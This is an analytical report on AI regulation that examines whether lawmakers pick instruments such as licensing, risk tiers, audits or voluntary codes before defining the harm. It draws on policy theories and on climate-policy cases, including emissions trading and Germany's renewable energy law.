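# Choosing the Regulatory Instrument Before Defining the Harm in AI Law

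## Instruments, harms and the order in which laws settle them

AI law is the body of statutes, regulations and official commitments that governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It has grown quickly. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

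The drafters of an AI law must decide which harm it should prevent and which regulatory instrument to use. A regulatory instrument is a legal or administrative tool for changing people's behaviour, such as a licence or a ban. Official manuals tell lawmakers to start with the harm, but critics suspect that AI policy has sometimes started with the instrument. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) complain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that people who call for regulation can be "wildly imprecise" about which harms their preferred mechanism should address. A law or policy is instrument-first if its drafters settled the instrument before they defined the problem.

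### The main instruments

Most of the instruments apply to road traffic. Licensing means that an activity may not begin without official permission, as when a driver must pass a test before driving alone. Many states use something like risk tiers, asking more of lorry drivers than of moped riders. Carmakers may adopt a voluntary code by agreeing among themselves to fit a device that no statute requires. A government can also oblige manufacturers to publish crash-test results (a disclosure duty), forbid drunk driving (a ban), or make careless drivers pay for the injuries they cause (liability).

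In AI, a voluntary code is a set of commitments that companies accept without legal compulsion, such as a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023), a manual for the officials who prepare EU laws, says that such agreements work when the interests of the industry and of society coincide, and that they may also appear when an industry fears a coming law. In its example, again from the car industry, European, Japanese and Korean manufacturers had agreed to cut the carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars, and by 2007 they had made progress towards a target of 140 grams per kilometre. But the Commission concluded that the EU would miss its goal of 120 grams by 2012 without further measures, so it announced a binding law to address the same problem.

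Risk tiers sort AI systems into classes and attach heavier duties to the higher classes. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known example. Legislators have based the classes on different measures. Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, contrast the EU Act, which sets safety requirements by degree of risk, with Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which they read as classifying systems by level of harm.

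A licence for AI would require a company to get permission before it trains, releases or operates a model. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, which summarises the work of Guha and colleagues, the government would first need a dedicated agency, and clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing models before they reach the market. Setting these up would take months, if not years. Dismantling them would also cost money, which is one way an early choice could lead to lock-in, where it becomes too costly or politically hard to reverse.

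An instrument's name can be misleading. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for leading AI companies to share their models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order explicitly prohibits any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, presents the scheme as a licensing regime in effect. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 then appeared to be going only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. If the essay is right, a company that volunteers under this order is in much the same position as one that applies for a permit. An instrument is therefore better judged by what a company may do without the government's agreement than by its title.

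### Harm, hazard, risk and the problem definition

At a junction where lorries turn across a cycle lane, a turning lorry is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. A cyclist's death under its wheels is a harm, a setback that happens to identifiable people or institutions. Risk is the chance of a harm combined with its severity. It is always a forecast, so a junction can carry a high risk for years before anybody dies there.

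The European Commission's toolbox expresses risk as the negative impact of a hazard multiplied by its likelihood, but notes that the two are not independent, because the damage depends partly on how people prepare. It also separates exposure from vulnerability. For example, a van driver and a cyclist may both be in the path of the same lorry, but the cyclist is far more likely to die.

The same distinctions apply to AI. Coleman and her co-authors cite a recruiting tool that Amazon developed. In theory it could have reduced human bias, but by their account it favoured men over women. Discrimination was a risk of using the tool, and it became a harm when the tool marked a woman down. They still want regulators to concentrate on risk, because newer systems behave unpredictably and a rule that applies only after an injury comes too late for the first people injured. That is a fair argument, but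 a forecast can also leave out people whose losses nobody thought to predict.

A problem definition says which harm a law addresses, who suffers it and what causes it. "Too many people die on the roads" states only the harm. The toolbox uses road deaths to show why the cause matters. The deaths may come from the design of cars, bad infrastructure or the behaviour of drivers, and bad driving may come from phones, poor training or fatigue. Governments that name the same harm can therefore choose different instruments. One that blames phones will ban them at the wheel, one that blames fatigue will limit working hours, and one that blames a junction will rebuild it.

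Defining a problem is also different from pointing out that an instrument is missing, as in "The town has no speed cameras." The toolbox lists confusing the two as a common mistake among officials, who write that a problem exists because there is no EU framework, measure or database for it.

Peters (2005), in *The Problem of Policy Problems*, observed that scholars of policy design have studied instruments more closely than the problems they are for. He split the work of defining a problem into two steps. First, people decide what the problem is about, such as whether the fertiliser on Midwestern farmland is a matter of agricultural productivity or environmental protection. Their answer affects how large a part each government body plays. Second, they describe the problem closely enough to match it with a tool. Peters argued that labels like "health" or "agriculture" do badly at the second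 step because problems within one department's field can differ a great deal, while the label suggests that the department's usual tools will fit them all. "AI" seems at least as poor a label by that standard.

### The textbook order

Governments have published guidance in which they plan to define the problem, set objectives, consider options and then choose one. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) set seven questions for a legislative impact assessment, which is a government's own study of a proposed law's problem, options, costs and benefits. A company impact assessment, by contrast, is a study that a law requires a firm to make of its own AI system. Under the guidelines, officials must say what the problem is, why the EU should act, what the action should achieve, what options exist, what effects each would have, how the options compare, and how they will monitor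 the result. A preferred option appears only at the sixth question. The chapters of the Commission's *Better regulation toolbox*, in its current online edition, follow the same order, from analysing problems through risk, objectives and options to "the choice of policy instruments". The British guidance *Types of assessment which may be required under the Better Regulation Framework* also tells officials to compare several solutions to a policy problem before they select one.

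An official can follow the form of this sequence and still defeat its purpose. One way is what the 2023 toolbox calls "backward engineering", in which the author of the problem analysis already has a particular option in mind. Another, which is harder to spot, is to build each option by adding measures to the previous one. The measures in option 1 then appear in every option, so comparing the options cannot rule them out. An impact assessment may therefore list several options even though the main question was decided before the comparison began.

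The sequence is also looser in practice than a list of questions suggests. The 2021 guidelines describe an iterative process in which officials start with broad ideas of both the problem and the solutions, then narrow them together. The guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission, and they allow exemptions for emergencies and political urgency. A minister can properly start with a licence in mind, as long as findings about the problem could still change that choice.

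The scope of the exemptions is disputed. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission set minimum contents for the analysis behind its most urgent proposals, starting with a definition of the problem, but allowed officials to publish that analysis up to three months after adopting the proposal. The Commission presents this as a minimum standard for emergency lawmaking. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum on constitutional law, sees it as making permanent the poor practice of 2025, when the Commission adopted its "omnibus" packages of amendments without standard impact assessments and the European Ombudsman found its claims of urgency insufficiently justified. Officials who publish their analysis late may still have understood the problem when they adopted the proposal, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

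### Why AI strains that order

AI has many uses, which can cause different kinds of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein sort these harms into six groups: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Guha and colleagues list ten kinds, including environmental damage and shifts in geopolitical power, which are not among the six groups. A single practice can also belong to several groups. When a shop uses AI to charge customers different prices, it may invade their privacy, overcharge them, and charge more to people of one race or religion. A legislator who sets out to "regulate AI" therefore still has to choose which harm to address, and the choice matters because victims and causes differ between harms.

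Naming a group of harms, such as "bias," is not enough either. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. A remedy for one harm can also make another worse. For example, a company generally has to know the race of the people in its data to find out whether a system treats racial groups differently, but a strict privacy rule might forbid it to collect that information. Guha and colleagues call such clashes value conflict and distinguish them from regulatory mismatch, where an instrument does not reach the harm it is meant to address.

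Some of the harms that people fear most, such as a pandemic that a terrorist designs with a chatbot's help, have not happened. There are no victims to count, so the usual evidence of a problem's size is missing. The textbook order allows for such cases. Under the precautionary principle, EU officials may act on the potential for serious harm while scientists are still uncertain about its form or magnitude, and the measures are provisional until better evidence arrives. But officials still have to say who might suffer what harm, and how.

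Guha and colleagues argued in 2024 that restricting language models might be a poor way to prevent biological attacks, because models then offered little that a reader could not find on Wikipedia, and because an attacker also needs a laboratory and raw materials. Models have since become far more capable, so the comparison with Wikipedia is dated, but the second reason still holds. If an attack requires a model, a laboratory and a supplier, a government can regulate any of the three, and it cannot choose sensibly among them without a view of how the attack would happen.

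### The three-question test

Since drafters can attach a list of harms to almost any bill, the presence of a harm in the text shows little. Three questions together show more:

1. Did the lawmakers name a harm?
2. Do the law's duties depend on that harm?
3. Would a different harm have led to a different instrument?

In a hypothetical case, a parliament finds that screening software rejects qualified job applicants with disabilities because it marks down career gaps caused by illness. A bill then requires employers who use such software to tell rejected applicants that they use it, to have a person reconsider the application on request, and to pay compensation where the software counted an illness against someone. The bill identifies the harm, who suffers it and why, and its duties apply only when an applicant is rejected. The choice of instrument follows from that harm. A right to have a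 job application reconsidered would do nothing about faked videos of election candidates, so a parliament worried about those would need a different instrument.

The second bill opens with the same finding, word for word. Its working clauses require any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power to enter the model in a national register and file a yearly description of it. A laboratory with a large weather-forecasting model would have to comply, but an employer using a small, old screening program would not, even though that program is quite possibly the one that caused the trouble. The opening could be about election videos or pandemics instead, and the working clauses would not need to change. The bill names a harm as clearly as the first one does, but it fails the second and third questions.

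A law can also fall between the two. If the second bill required each registered company to check its model for discrimination against disabled people, that duty would depend on the harm, but the register would not. The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns a law that nobody wrote. Swapping the harm in the preamble, as above, gives a rough answer, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about it.

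The test examines how a law fits together, so it reveals little about whether the instrument was chosen before the harm was defined. A skilled drafter can choose the instrument first, then write duties that suit a harm perfectly, and the law would pass. A law can also fail the test and still be useful. A register of large models could be sensible for a government that does not yet know which harms to worry about, because it would show officials who is building what. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend rules that would gather information about emerging risks, such as adverse event reporting. A government that wants a register for this reason can say that the problem is its own lack of information. That is a different claim from the one in the second bill's preamble, and lawmakers should have to defend it separately.

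### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Determining whether a real law was instrument-first requires evidence of both fit and timing, and no single source supplies both. Legal analysis provides evidence of fit, because a close reading of the duties can show which harms an instrument is able to reach and which it misses. The text alone is not enough to establish whether lawmakers settled on the instrument or the harm first.

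Drafting records are the closest evidence of timing, because impact assessments, consultation papers, early drafts and speeches carry dates that let a reader see whether a licence or a set of tiers appeared before any account of the harm. But officials write many of these papers to justify a proposal, sometimes after the decision, so the records can look orderly even when the reasoning was worked out backward. Theories of policymaking explain why policymakers might have a solution before they have a problem, and suggest what traces to look for. They make the pattern plausible in general but cannot establish it for any particular law.

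Whether a first instrument shapes later law is a separate question that requires a longer record. Climate policy has one, since governments have been adopting, tightening and replacing climate measures for decades, but lessons about carbon may not apply to software. The amendment histories of AI bills are more direct evidence. They show what legislators kept, dropped or postponed after objections, but they cover only a few years, and an instrument may survive either because it works or because it is hard to replace. Comparing countries can help separate these explanations. If governments that feared the same harm chose different instruments, the harm did not dictate the choice. But governments copy one another's laws, so countries with the same instrument may not have chosen it independently.

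## Why policymakers often have a solution before a problem

The official manuals assume that a government finds a problem and then looks for an instrument to deal with it. Scholars of organisations and politics have doubted for more than fifty years that this is the usual order. Their theories explain how an instrument can come first without anybody being careless or corrupt, and suggest what readers might look for in AI bills.

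### The garbage can

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) described organisations whose members have inconsistent goals, poorly understand how the organisation works, and come and go. Universities were their main example. They compared each occasion for a decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them at the time. The decision then depends a good deal on which problems and solutions happen to be in the can together.

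"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" argues that a solution can exist without a problem. It describes a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question", rather than just something a firm discovers when it needs help with its payroll. People who make computers want to sell them, so salespeople visit offices and suggest uses for them.

They also built a simulation in which ten decision makers faced ten choices and twenty problems over twenty rounds. Each problem attached to a choice increased the energy (roughly, time and attention) needed to make it. Together, the ten could supply 3.3 useful units of energy a round. In the version where each problem required 1.1 units, they could settle a choice with three problems attached in one round by all working on it. In the version where each problem required 3.3 units, they could settle a choice with only one. A choice with no problems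 attached required no energy, so they could make it immediately without solving any problem.

The simulation represents a busy institution fairly well, but it does not show solutions arriving before problems, because it reduces the particular solutions in the article's verbal theory to a single number that scales everyone's energy. The evidence that solutions can come first is therefore the university studies that the three authors drew on. They said their theory would describe part of almost any organisation's activity, but not all of it. A parliament fits the theory in some ways, since its members disagree about goals and move between committees. A ministry whose lawyers spend three years on one bill fits less well.

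### Kingdon's three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon adapted the garbage can model to explain how issues reach the US government's agenda. As Beland, Howlett and Mukherjee (2017) explain in *Instrument constituencies and public policy-making*, he described separate streams of problems, policy proposals, and politics, such as elections and changes of government. The streams come together when an event, often unexpected, opens a window of opportunity. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then join a proposal to a problem while the politics allow it.

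A short window favours whoever already has a proposal. In a passage that Hudson reproduces in *Instrument Constituencies*, Kingdon wrote that advocates "look for current problems to which to attach their pet solution". Before a window opens, they get specialists and the public used to the idea. Suppose an official has long wanted a national register of algorithms, but nobody has been interested. Then a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. The minister is sincerely concerned and needs a bill within weeks, and the register is the only scheme that anyone has drafted, but it may do nothing to prevent similar harm.

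Researchers have applied Kingdon's streams to AI policy, but have so far shown little about harm. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) used them to compare the Gulf monarchies' national AI strategies. In the United Arab Emirates, the problem was the need to diversify the economy and improve public services. Bahrain was already using AI in government services, including chatbots, but had not clearly stated a problem beyond efficiency. Because these strategies are plans for promoting AI, they cannot show how a government chooses a restriction.

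Kingdon's account is also unclear, according to Beland and colleagues, about who defines problems and who selects one alternative over others. This matters because, if solutions often come before problems, someone must be keeping them ready.

### People who keep an instrument alive

Under emissions trading, a government limits pollution and lets firms buy and sell permits to pollute. In *Innovation processes in governance*, Voß (2007) followed emissions trading from air pollution policy in the United States to climate policy in the European Union, and found that it had developed partly independently of the problems and goals it was meant to serve. In 2014 Voß and Arno Simons proposed the term "instrument constituency" for the people who carry such a tool from one place to another. An instrument constituency is a network of people from universities, consultancies, government, business and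 campaign groups who share an interest in a particular instrument.

Voß and Simons's *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation* distinguishes two kinds of promise that hold an instrument constituency together. Functional promises concern public results, such as cleaner air, while structural promises concern new positions for the people involved. Experts in a constituency, Voß and Simons write, live for the instrument but also live off it. This need not involve bad faith, since someone who has spent ten years designing permit markets can honestly see a use for one in most places.

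Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems* (2016), used the idea to fill the gap Kingdon left. They divided the people who make policy into three groups. Epistemic communities, mostly scientists and other experts, work out what the problem is. Instrument constituencies, made up of consultants, administrators and technicians, develop and promote tools. Advocacy coalitions of politicians, parties and legislators share political beliefs and fight to get a policy adopted. If the groups work separately, instrument constituencies can start developing a tool before epistemic communities start defining a problem. Béland and Howlett think much of policymaking consists of matching tools to problems afterwards.

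One of the two case studies, both from social policy, is social insurance, which pays benefits out of contributions from wages. It began in Germany under Bismarck in the late nineteenth century, and reformers and officials elsewhere studied it and campaigned for it in their own countries. In the United States, the American Association for Labor Legislation, founded in 1905, promoted it as a solution to problems ranging from illness to unemployment. The International Labour Organization later promoted it around the world.

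The other case is pension privatisation, in which workers save in personal investment accounts instead of relying on a guaranteed state pension. Chile's military government introduced it in the early 1980s. Sympathetic economists recommended it abroad, often regardless of how well a country's existing pensions were working, and the World Bank backed it in 1994. José Piñera, a former Chilean minister, lobbied for it in countries as different as Kazakhstan and the United States. Supporters soon tied it to worries about the cost of ageing populations.

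The pension case also shows that a well-organised constituency with a ready tool can still lose. The International Labour Organization backed guaranteed pensions against the World Bank's personal accounts, so two constituencies were competing over pension reform. Privatisation spread quickly in Latin America and Eastern Europe in the mid-1990s but met more resistance in Western Europe and North America. The World Bank became more critical of privatisation after its leadership changed, and adoptions have declined since the mid-2000s.

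Béland and Howlett admit that there is "only limited empirical evidence" for instrument constituencies, and say their short case studies are meant to show that these groups exist outside environmental policy, without making strict causal arguments. Yet they conclude that solutions preceding problems "can commonly be the norm", which two cases cannot establish, especially two with such visible campaigners. In the social insurance case, a person could also have recommended insurance for both sickness and unemployment because it suits both, since workers lose their wages either way. In the American part of that case, Béland and Howlett call the officials and academics who promoted insurance an "epistemic community", the label they had reserved for people who define problems. This suggests that others may also find the two groups hard to tell apart.

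### Later tests

Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, reviewed 17 case studies, including the original one, and asked what evidence would distinguish an instrument constituency from an ordinary coalition. Piross gives more weight to two signs. Members keep the same instrument while its stated purpose changes, and they promote it in several policy fields and at several stages, from design to evaluation. Conferences and associations do not distinguish a constituency, because every organised group has them.

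Some of the studies found that a policy's purpose changed. Mexico began paying landowners to protect ecosystems as an environmental measure and later presented the payments mainly as a way to reduce poverty. German officials first justified support for regional clusters of firms as a way to develop the regions, and later as a way to make research internationally competitive. In Britain, the instruments of "social investment" stayed much the same while the problems they were supposed to solve kept changing.

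This collection is biased because Piross included only articles that had the concept in the title or abstract and connected their observations to its propositions. A 2024 study of administrative reform in Italy looked for a constituency and did not find one, but Piross left it out of the main analysis because it contained too little detail on the propositions. The 17 studies are therefore good evidence that constituencies exist, but they are a poor guide to how common they are.

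Perl and Burke's comparison of fuel taxes, one of the 17, is more useful on the consequences. In the United States, road engineers, carmakers and others supported a fuel tax with its revenue reserved for building roads. They presented it as a technical matter, won support from both parties, and kept the tax in place as it became less effective. In Australia, fuel taxation caused more political conflict and its supporters failed to entrench it. This is only two countries, but it suggests that an instrument nobody argues about may be harder to correct.

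*Who Built Emissions Trading?*, a 2026 conference paper, traces the membership of one constituency, the International Emissions Trading Association, from 2002 to 2025. The association began as a fairly narrow group of energy and industrial firms and later took in many more banks, consultancies and standards organisations, as a theory about people who make their living from an instrument would predict. But industrial firms kept disproportionate influence on its board. These firms have their own reasons to care how governments limit their pollution, so attachment to the instrument cannot fully explain the association's support for emissions trading.

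Even evidence-based policy may have a constituency that promotes it. Governments have remained enthusiastic about it despite evidence against it, and *The neglected politics behind evidence-based policy* (2021) finds that its spread involved some of the same dynamics as other policy instruments with constituencies, including structural promises (benefits that supporters expect for themselves).

### Could AI audits or evaluations have a constituency?

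An AI constituency might form around outside audits of a company's system, risk management frameworks, or evaluations that test a model for dangerous abilities. This is a hypothesis, and none of the 17 studies that Piross reviewed concerns AI. There are only traces of the kind the theory predicts.

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) recommends designing institutions for AI audits and training people to carry them out, so it proposes an auditing profession as well as audits. It also examines a particular use, recruitment software, which is some evidence that it was written with a problem in mind. Audits are one of several governance measures that need staff. According to Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, the ethical principles that governments and companies published from the mid-2010s have turned into ethics boards, algorithmic impact assessments and auditing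 frameworks.

People in risk management have applied an existing tool to a new problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework with four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) describes as the dominant working instrument of AI governance internationally. In February 2026, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley extended the same four functions to autonomous AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with little supervision. This may reflect a constituency attached to the framework, or simply a sensible decision to reuse a general framework rather than write another.

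The closest thing to evidence that AI evaluations have an instrument constituency, Béland and Howlett's term for a group united by support for a policy tool, is a poll reported in the research survey *AI Alignment* (2023). In that poll, 98% of respondents approved of risk assessments before release, tests for hazardous capabilities and third-party audits at the laboratories trying to build human-level AI. But people who share a fear of dangerous AI would also agree on these measures, and they would be closer to an epistemic community, a group united by its understanding of a problem.

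Large AI companies might also promote audits because they can afford one that would put a small rival out of business. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, because they have more at stake than scattered consumers do.

Piross's criteria suggest how to tell these explanations apart. If the same people proposed audits against biased hiring one year and against engineered pandemics the next, with nearly the same audit and no serious discussion of alternatives, the hypothesis would look much stronger. Interviews in which they described looking for a new problem would be even better evidence. The audits might still work, and the fact that somebody earns a living from them is only a reason to check the claims made for them.

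### "Ready, fire, aim"

The theories so far explain why instruments come first, but not whether that is a mistake. Critics are sure that it is. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, describes rules that officials adopt before they understand the problem, or know that there is one, as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase it takes from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. It applies the phrase to proposals for a federal AI agency, for licensing advanced AI products and for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and argues that these proposals often lack detail about both the problem and the mechanism. It recommends a four-step version of the textbook order.

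The institute's best point is that mopping the floor will not help for long if the roof leaks. Similarly, if a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often, requiring staff to correct each error treats the symptom, whereas better training data may fix the cause. A government that chose its instrument first would quite likely not have looked for the cause.

The institute is less strict with the instruments it likes. It commends the voluntary measures of companies such as Google and Microsoft, especially because people are still learning what the risks of AI are. But a company that writes a voluntary code while the risks are unclear is also choosing an instrument before defining the harm. If not knowing the harm is an objection to licensing, the institute should at least question voluntary codes for the same reason.

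The charge also assumes that lawmakers could define the harm in time if they tried, which may be false for some systems. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that when nobody has seen a system's effects in use, both the harms and their probability are unknown, so it makes no sense to speak of "risks". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise disputes the common assumption that regulators can list AI's harms in advance. If they are right, a government that insists on a full problem definition will sometimes wait forever. The argument is equally a problem for risk tiers, such as the EU's, because officials cannot sort systems by a risk they cannot estimate.

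### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that we can control a technology before we know its harms, but that control is very expensive by the time we know them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the damage from lead in petrol. Today everybody knows about the damage, but change is slow and expensive because so many other things depend on cars.

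Something like this has happened with AI. Carvão and colleagues cite research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

Half of the dilemma is a reason not to act early, since too little is known at that stage to justify control, yet people often invoke it as an argument for early action. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. He also wanted to keep several technical options open so that society would not come to rely on one.

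Croy reasonably objects that correctability costs money, and somebody must decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew that air pollution needed monitoring. Without some ability to predict, the advice to stay flexible doesn't help policymakers decide what to do in a particular case. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. Forecasters could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908, and while knowledge is scarce it makes sense to pursue several options, some of them easy to correct. AI seems to be somewhere in between, with biased hiring software near the 1990 end and the social effects of capable agents nearer to 1908.

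Collingridge was writing about technologies, but laws also become hard to change. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive rules for new technologies risk "freezing early assumptions into law". An instrument constituency is one way this happens, since every new auditor and office is a reason to keep the audit. The American fuel tax that Perl and Burke studied lasted in much this way. The critics are therefore right that a badly aimed instrument may last a long time. Collingridge's argument implies that governments should prefer early instruments they can abandon and set a higher standard of proof for the others. A ban requires a good deal of knowledge. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on the global governance of AI, reports Maas's doubts about banning AI techniques, because many have both civilian and military uses and others do not match any identifiable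 harm.

### Waiting, and learning

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser respond to those who would rather wait that inaction is also a decision that shapes society, much as letting a factory pollute does. They reject the idea that a government gets only one chance to regulate a technology, since it can amend a rule when it learns more. But they concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability, so rules tend to persist even when the evidence changes, which is most of what the critics worry about.

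Waiting until a harm is clear also means that someone suffers it first. In its response to the British government's plans for AI, the Royal Statistical Society observed that events often drive regulation. It gave the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects and changed how regulators treat new medicines. The society supported a more proactive approach for AI.

Policymakers who name a harm early can also name the wrong one. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The officials had identified a harm, its victims and its cause, and were wrong about all three. If they had instead required railways to report every death and its circumstances, they would have learned about the boilers fairly soon, whatever anyone had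 feared at the start.

The strongest reason to choose some instruments before the harm is clear is that they can help officials gather evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that policymakers often lack the information to tell whether they need to intervene or which option would work. The adverse event reporting that Guha and colleagues recommend could supply some of it, as could a sandbox, in which a company tests its system under the regulator's supervision. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) treats technical sandboxes as the foundation of regulatory learning under the EU's AI Act. But officials learn only about the companies that join a sandbox, and a company may stay out to protect its secrets.

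The argument from learning also fails if nobody has to act on what they learn. Piross reports the political scientist Anthony Zito's suggestion that instruments include regular evaluations that must consider a broad range of alternatives. A legislature could go further and let a reporting law lapse after five years unless its supporters can show which harms the reports revealed. Auditors and consultants whose business had come to depend on the law would then have to identify the problem to keep it in force.

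## What climate policy shows about early choices and later rules

Most laws stay in force until a majority agrees to change them, and by then companies and officials may have arranged their work around them. Climate policy has existed long enough to show how early choices affect later ones. Germany has supported renewable electricity through various laws since 1991, and the European Union has run a market for emission permits since 2005. Some early choices made it harder to adopt better policies later, while others made those policies possible.

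### Why an early choice is hard to leave

People often use "path dependence" to mean little more than that history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, preferred a narrower meaning, in which each step in one direction makes it harder to turn back. Economists call this increasing returns.

He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at one half and rises to two thirds if the first ball is red. If the urn later holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the chance only from 50% to about 50.5%. The proportions therefore settle down, but nobody can predict where, and starting again would probably produce a different mixture. The first few draws,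 which are largely luck, affect the final mixture most.

The economist Brian Arthur identified four features that make a technology behave like the urn, and Douglass North applied them to institutions. Taxi licensing illustrates all four. Once a city has paid to set up a licensing office, each further licence costs little to issue (set-up costs). Officials and drivers get better at the procedure (learning). Insurers and airports begin to ask for the licence number, which makes the licence more useful to drivers who hold one (coordination). Drivers borrow money to get a licence because they expect the scheme to last, and then lobby to keep it (expectations).

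Pierson argues that it is often harder to change course in politics than in a market. A firm with a poor product loses customers to its rivals, but people who are badly served by a city's licensing office have no other office to go to. Politics also lacks "the measuring rod of price", so it is hard to tell whether a policy is failing, and harder to tell which part is to blame. Switching policies causes trouble before the next election, while the benefits come later and often go to someone else. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on a pension shortfall that he said would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers may also deliberately make a law hard to repeal because they expect their opponents to win office.

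The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that path dependence matters only where people could have chosen better at the time, and that such cases are rare because investors profit from backing the better option. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital for it, which seems right. Their first point is more useful for judging AI laws, because it implies that legislators who chose a sensible instrument on the evidence they had did not blunder, even if the instrument later proves hard to remove.

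Governments can sometimes force a jump from one path to another. Pierson's example is Britain's change to metric measures, which he considers a modest case. The switch was fairly inexpensive, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same time, which a state can do by law. He expects governments to be much less willing when switching is expensive. Governments can also change paths by learning from mistakes, but he thinks this works poorly in most of politics, with exceptions such as budget deficits and monetary policy, where outsiders can easily see how a government is doing.

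An institution's long life does not prove that it is locked into its path. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. That may reflect increasing returns, or members may have continued to value the associations. Pierson warns against assuming that an institution survives because it is useful, but it would be just as careless to assume that it survives because nobody can get rid of it.

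Lock-in is the extreme form of path dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes it as a past choice that makes the alternatives effectively unavailable. That definition is slightly too strict for laws, since a parliament can nearly always repeal a statute if it accepts the consequences. The same study uses the term "governance lock-in" for regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental effects, but that focus is lock-in only if something prevents regulators from widening it.

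### How a weak policy can prepare a strong one

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) asks whether path dependence can help governments make climate policy stricter over time. Most economists recommend carbon pricing, which uses a tax or tradable permits to charge polluters for each tonne they emit. In 2016, however, such schemes covered only about 13% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The paper suggests that governments can reach a high carbon price through policy sequencing, which means starting with less efficient but politically possible policies, with each stage making the next easier to adopt.

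They group the obstacles into four barriers:

- Cost: clean technology is expensive at first. A subsidy can create a market in which manufacturers learn to make it cheaply.
- Distribution: the firms that would pay are few and well organised, while the benefits are spread over everybody. An early policy can create firms that profit from climate action, or compensate the ones that lose.
- Institutions: a government may lack staff, data or legal power. A modest scheme can train officials, and a careful choice of instrument can avoid a veto.
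- Free riding: a country that cuts its emissions pays the cost but shares the benefit with the world, and its factories may move abroad. It can link its policy with other countries' or help to make clean technology cheap enough for them to want it.

Any member state can veto an EU tax, and Pahle and colleagues describe this as a decisive reason why the European Union adopted emissions trading instead. The harm was clear at the time, so the EU did not choose the instrument before defining the harm. But the case shows that lawmakers can know what they want to prevent and still choose an instrument for unrelated reasons.

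In one model of climate policy, the most restrictive barrier limits how strict the first policy can be. That policy then changes conditions in ways that lower the barrier, so a second policy can be stricter, up to the limit set by the next barrier. This can happen without anyone planning it. But a measure that lowers one barrier can raise another. For example, a carbon price may be the cheapest way to cut emissions but also drive factories abroad.

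Almost any two policies in a row can look like a sequence, so Pahle and colleagues say a researcher must show that a barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do rigorously.

#### Germany's renewable energy law

In 2000 Germany introduced a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for many years. Cost was the barrier, since solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt hour. The law explicitly aimed to lower costs, and they fell a great deal. In the late 2000s Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 20% to 30%, and it then set a goal of at least 80% by 2050.

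The law also directed benefits to manufacturers and investors outside the traditional energy companies, and these groups became a strong political force in its favour. In 2002, the environment minister took over responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had mainly promoted established industry and could have blocked the expansion.

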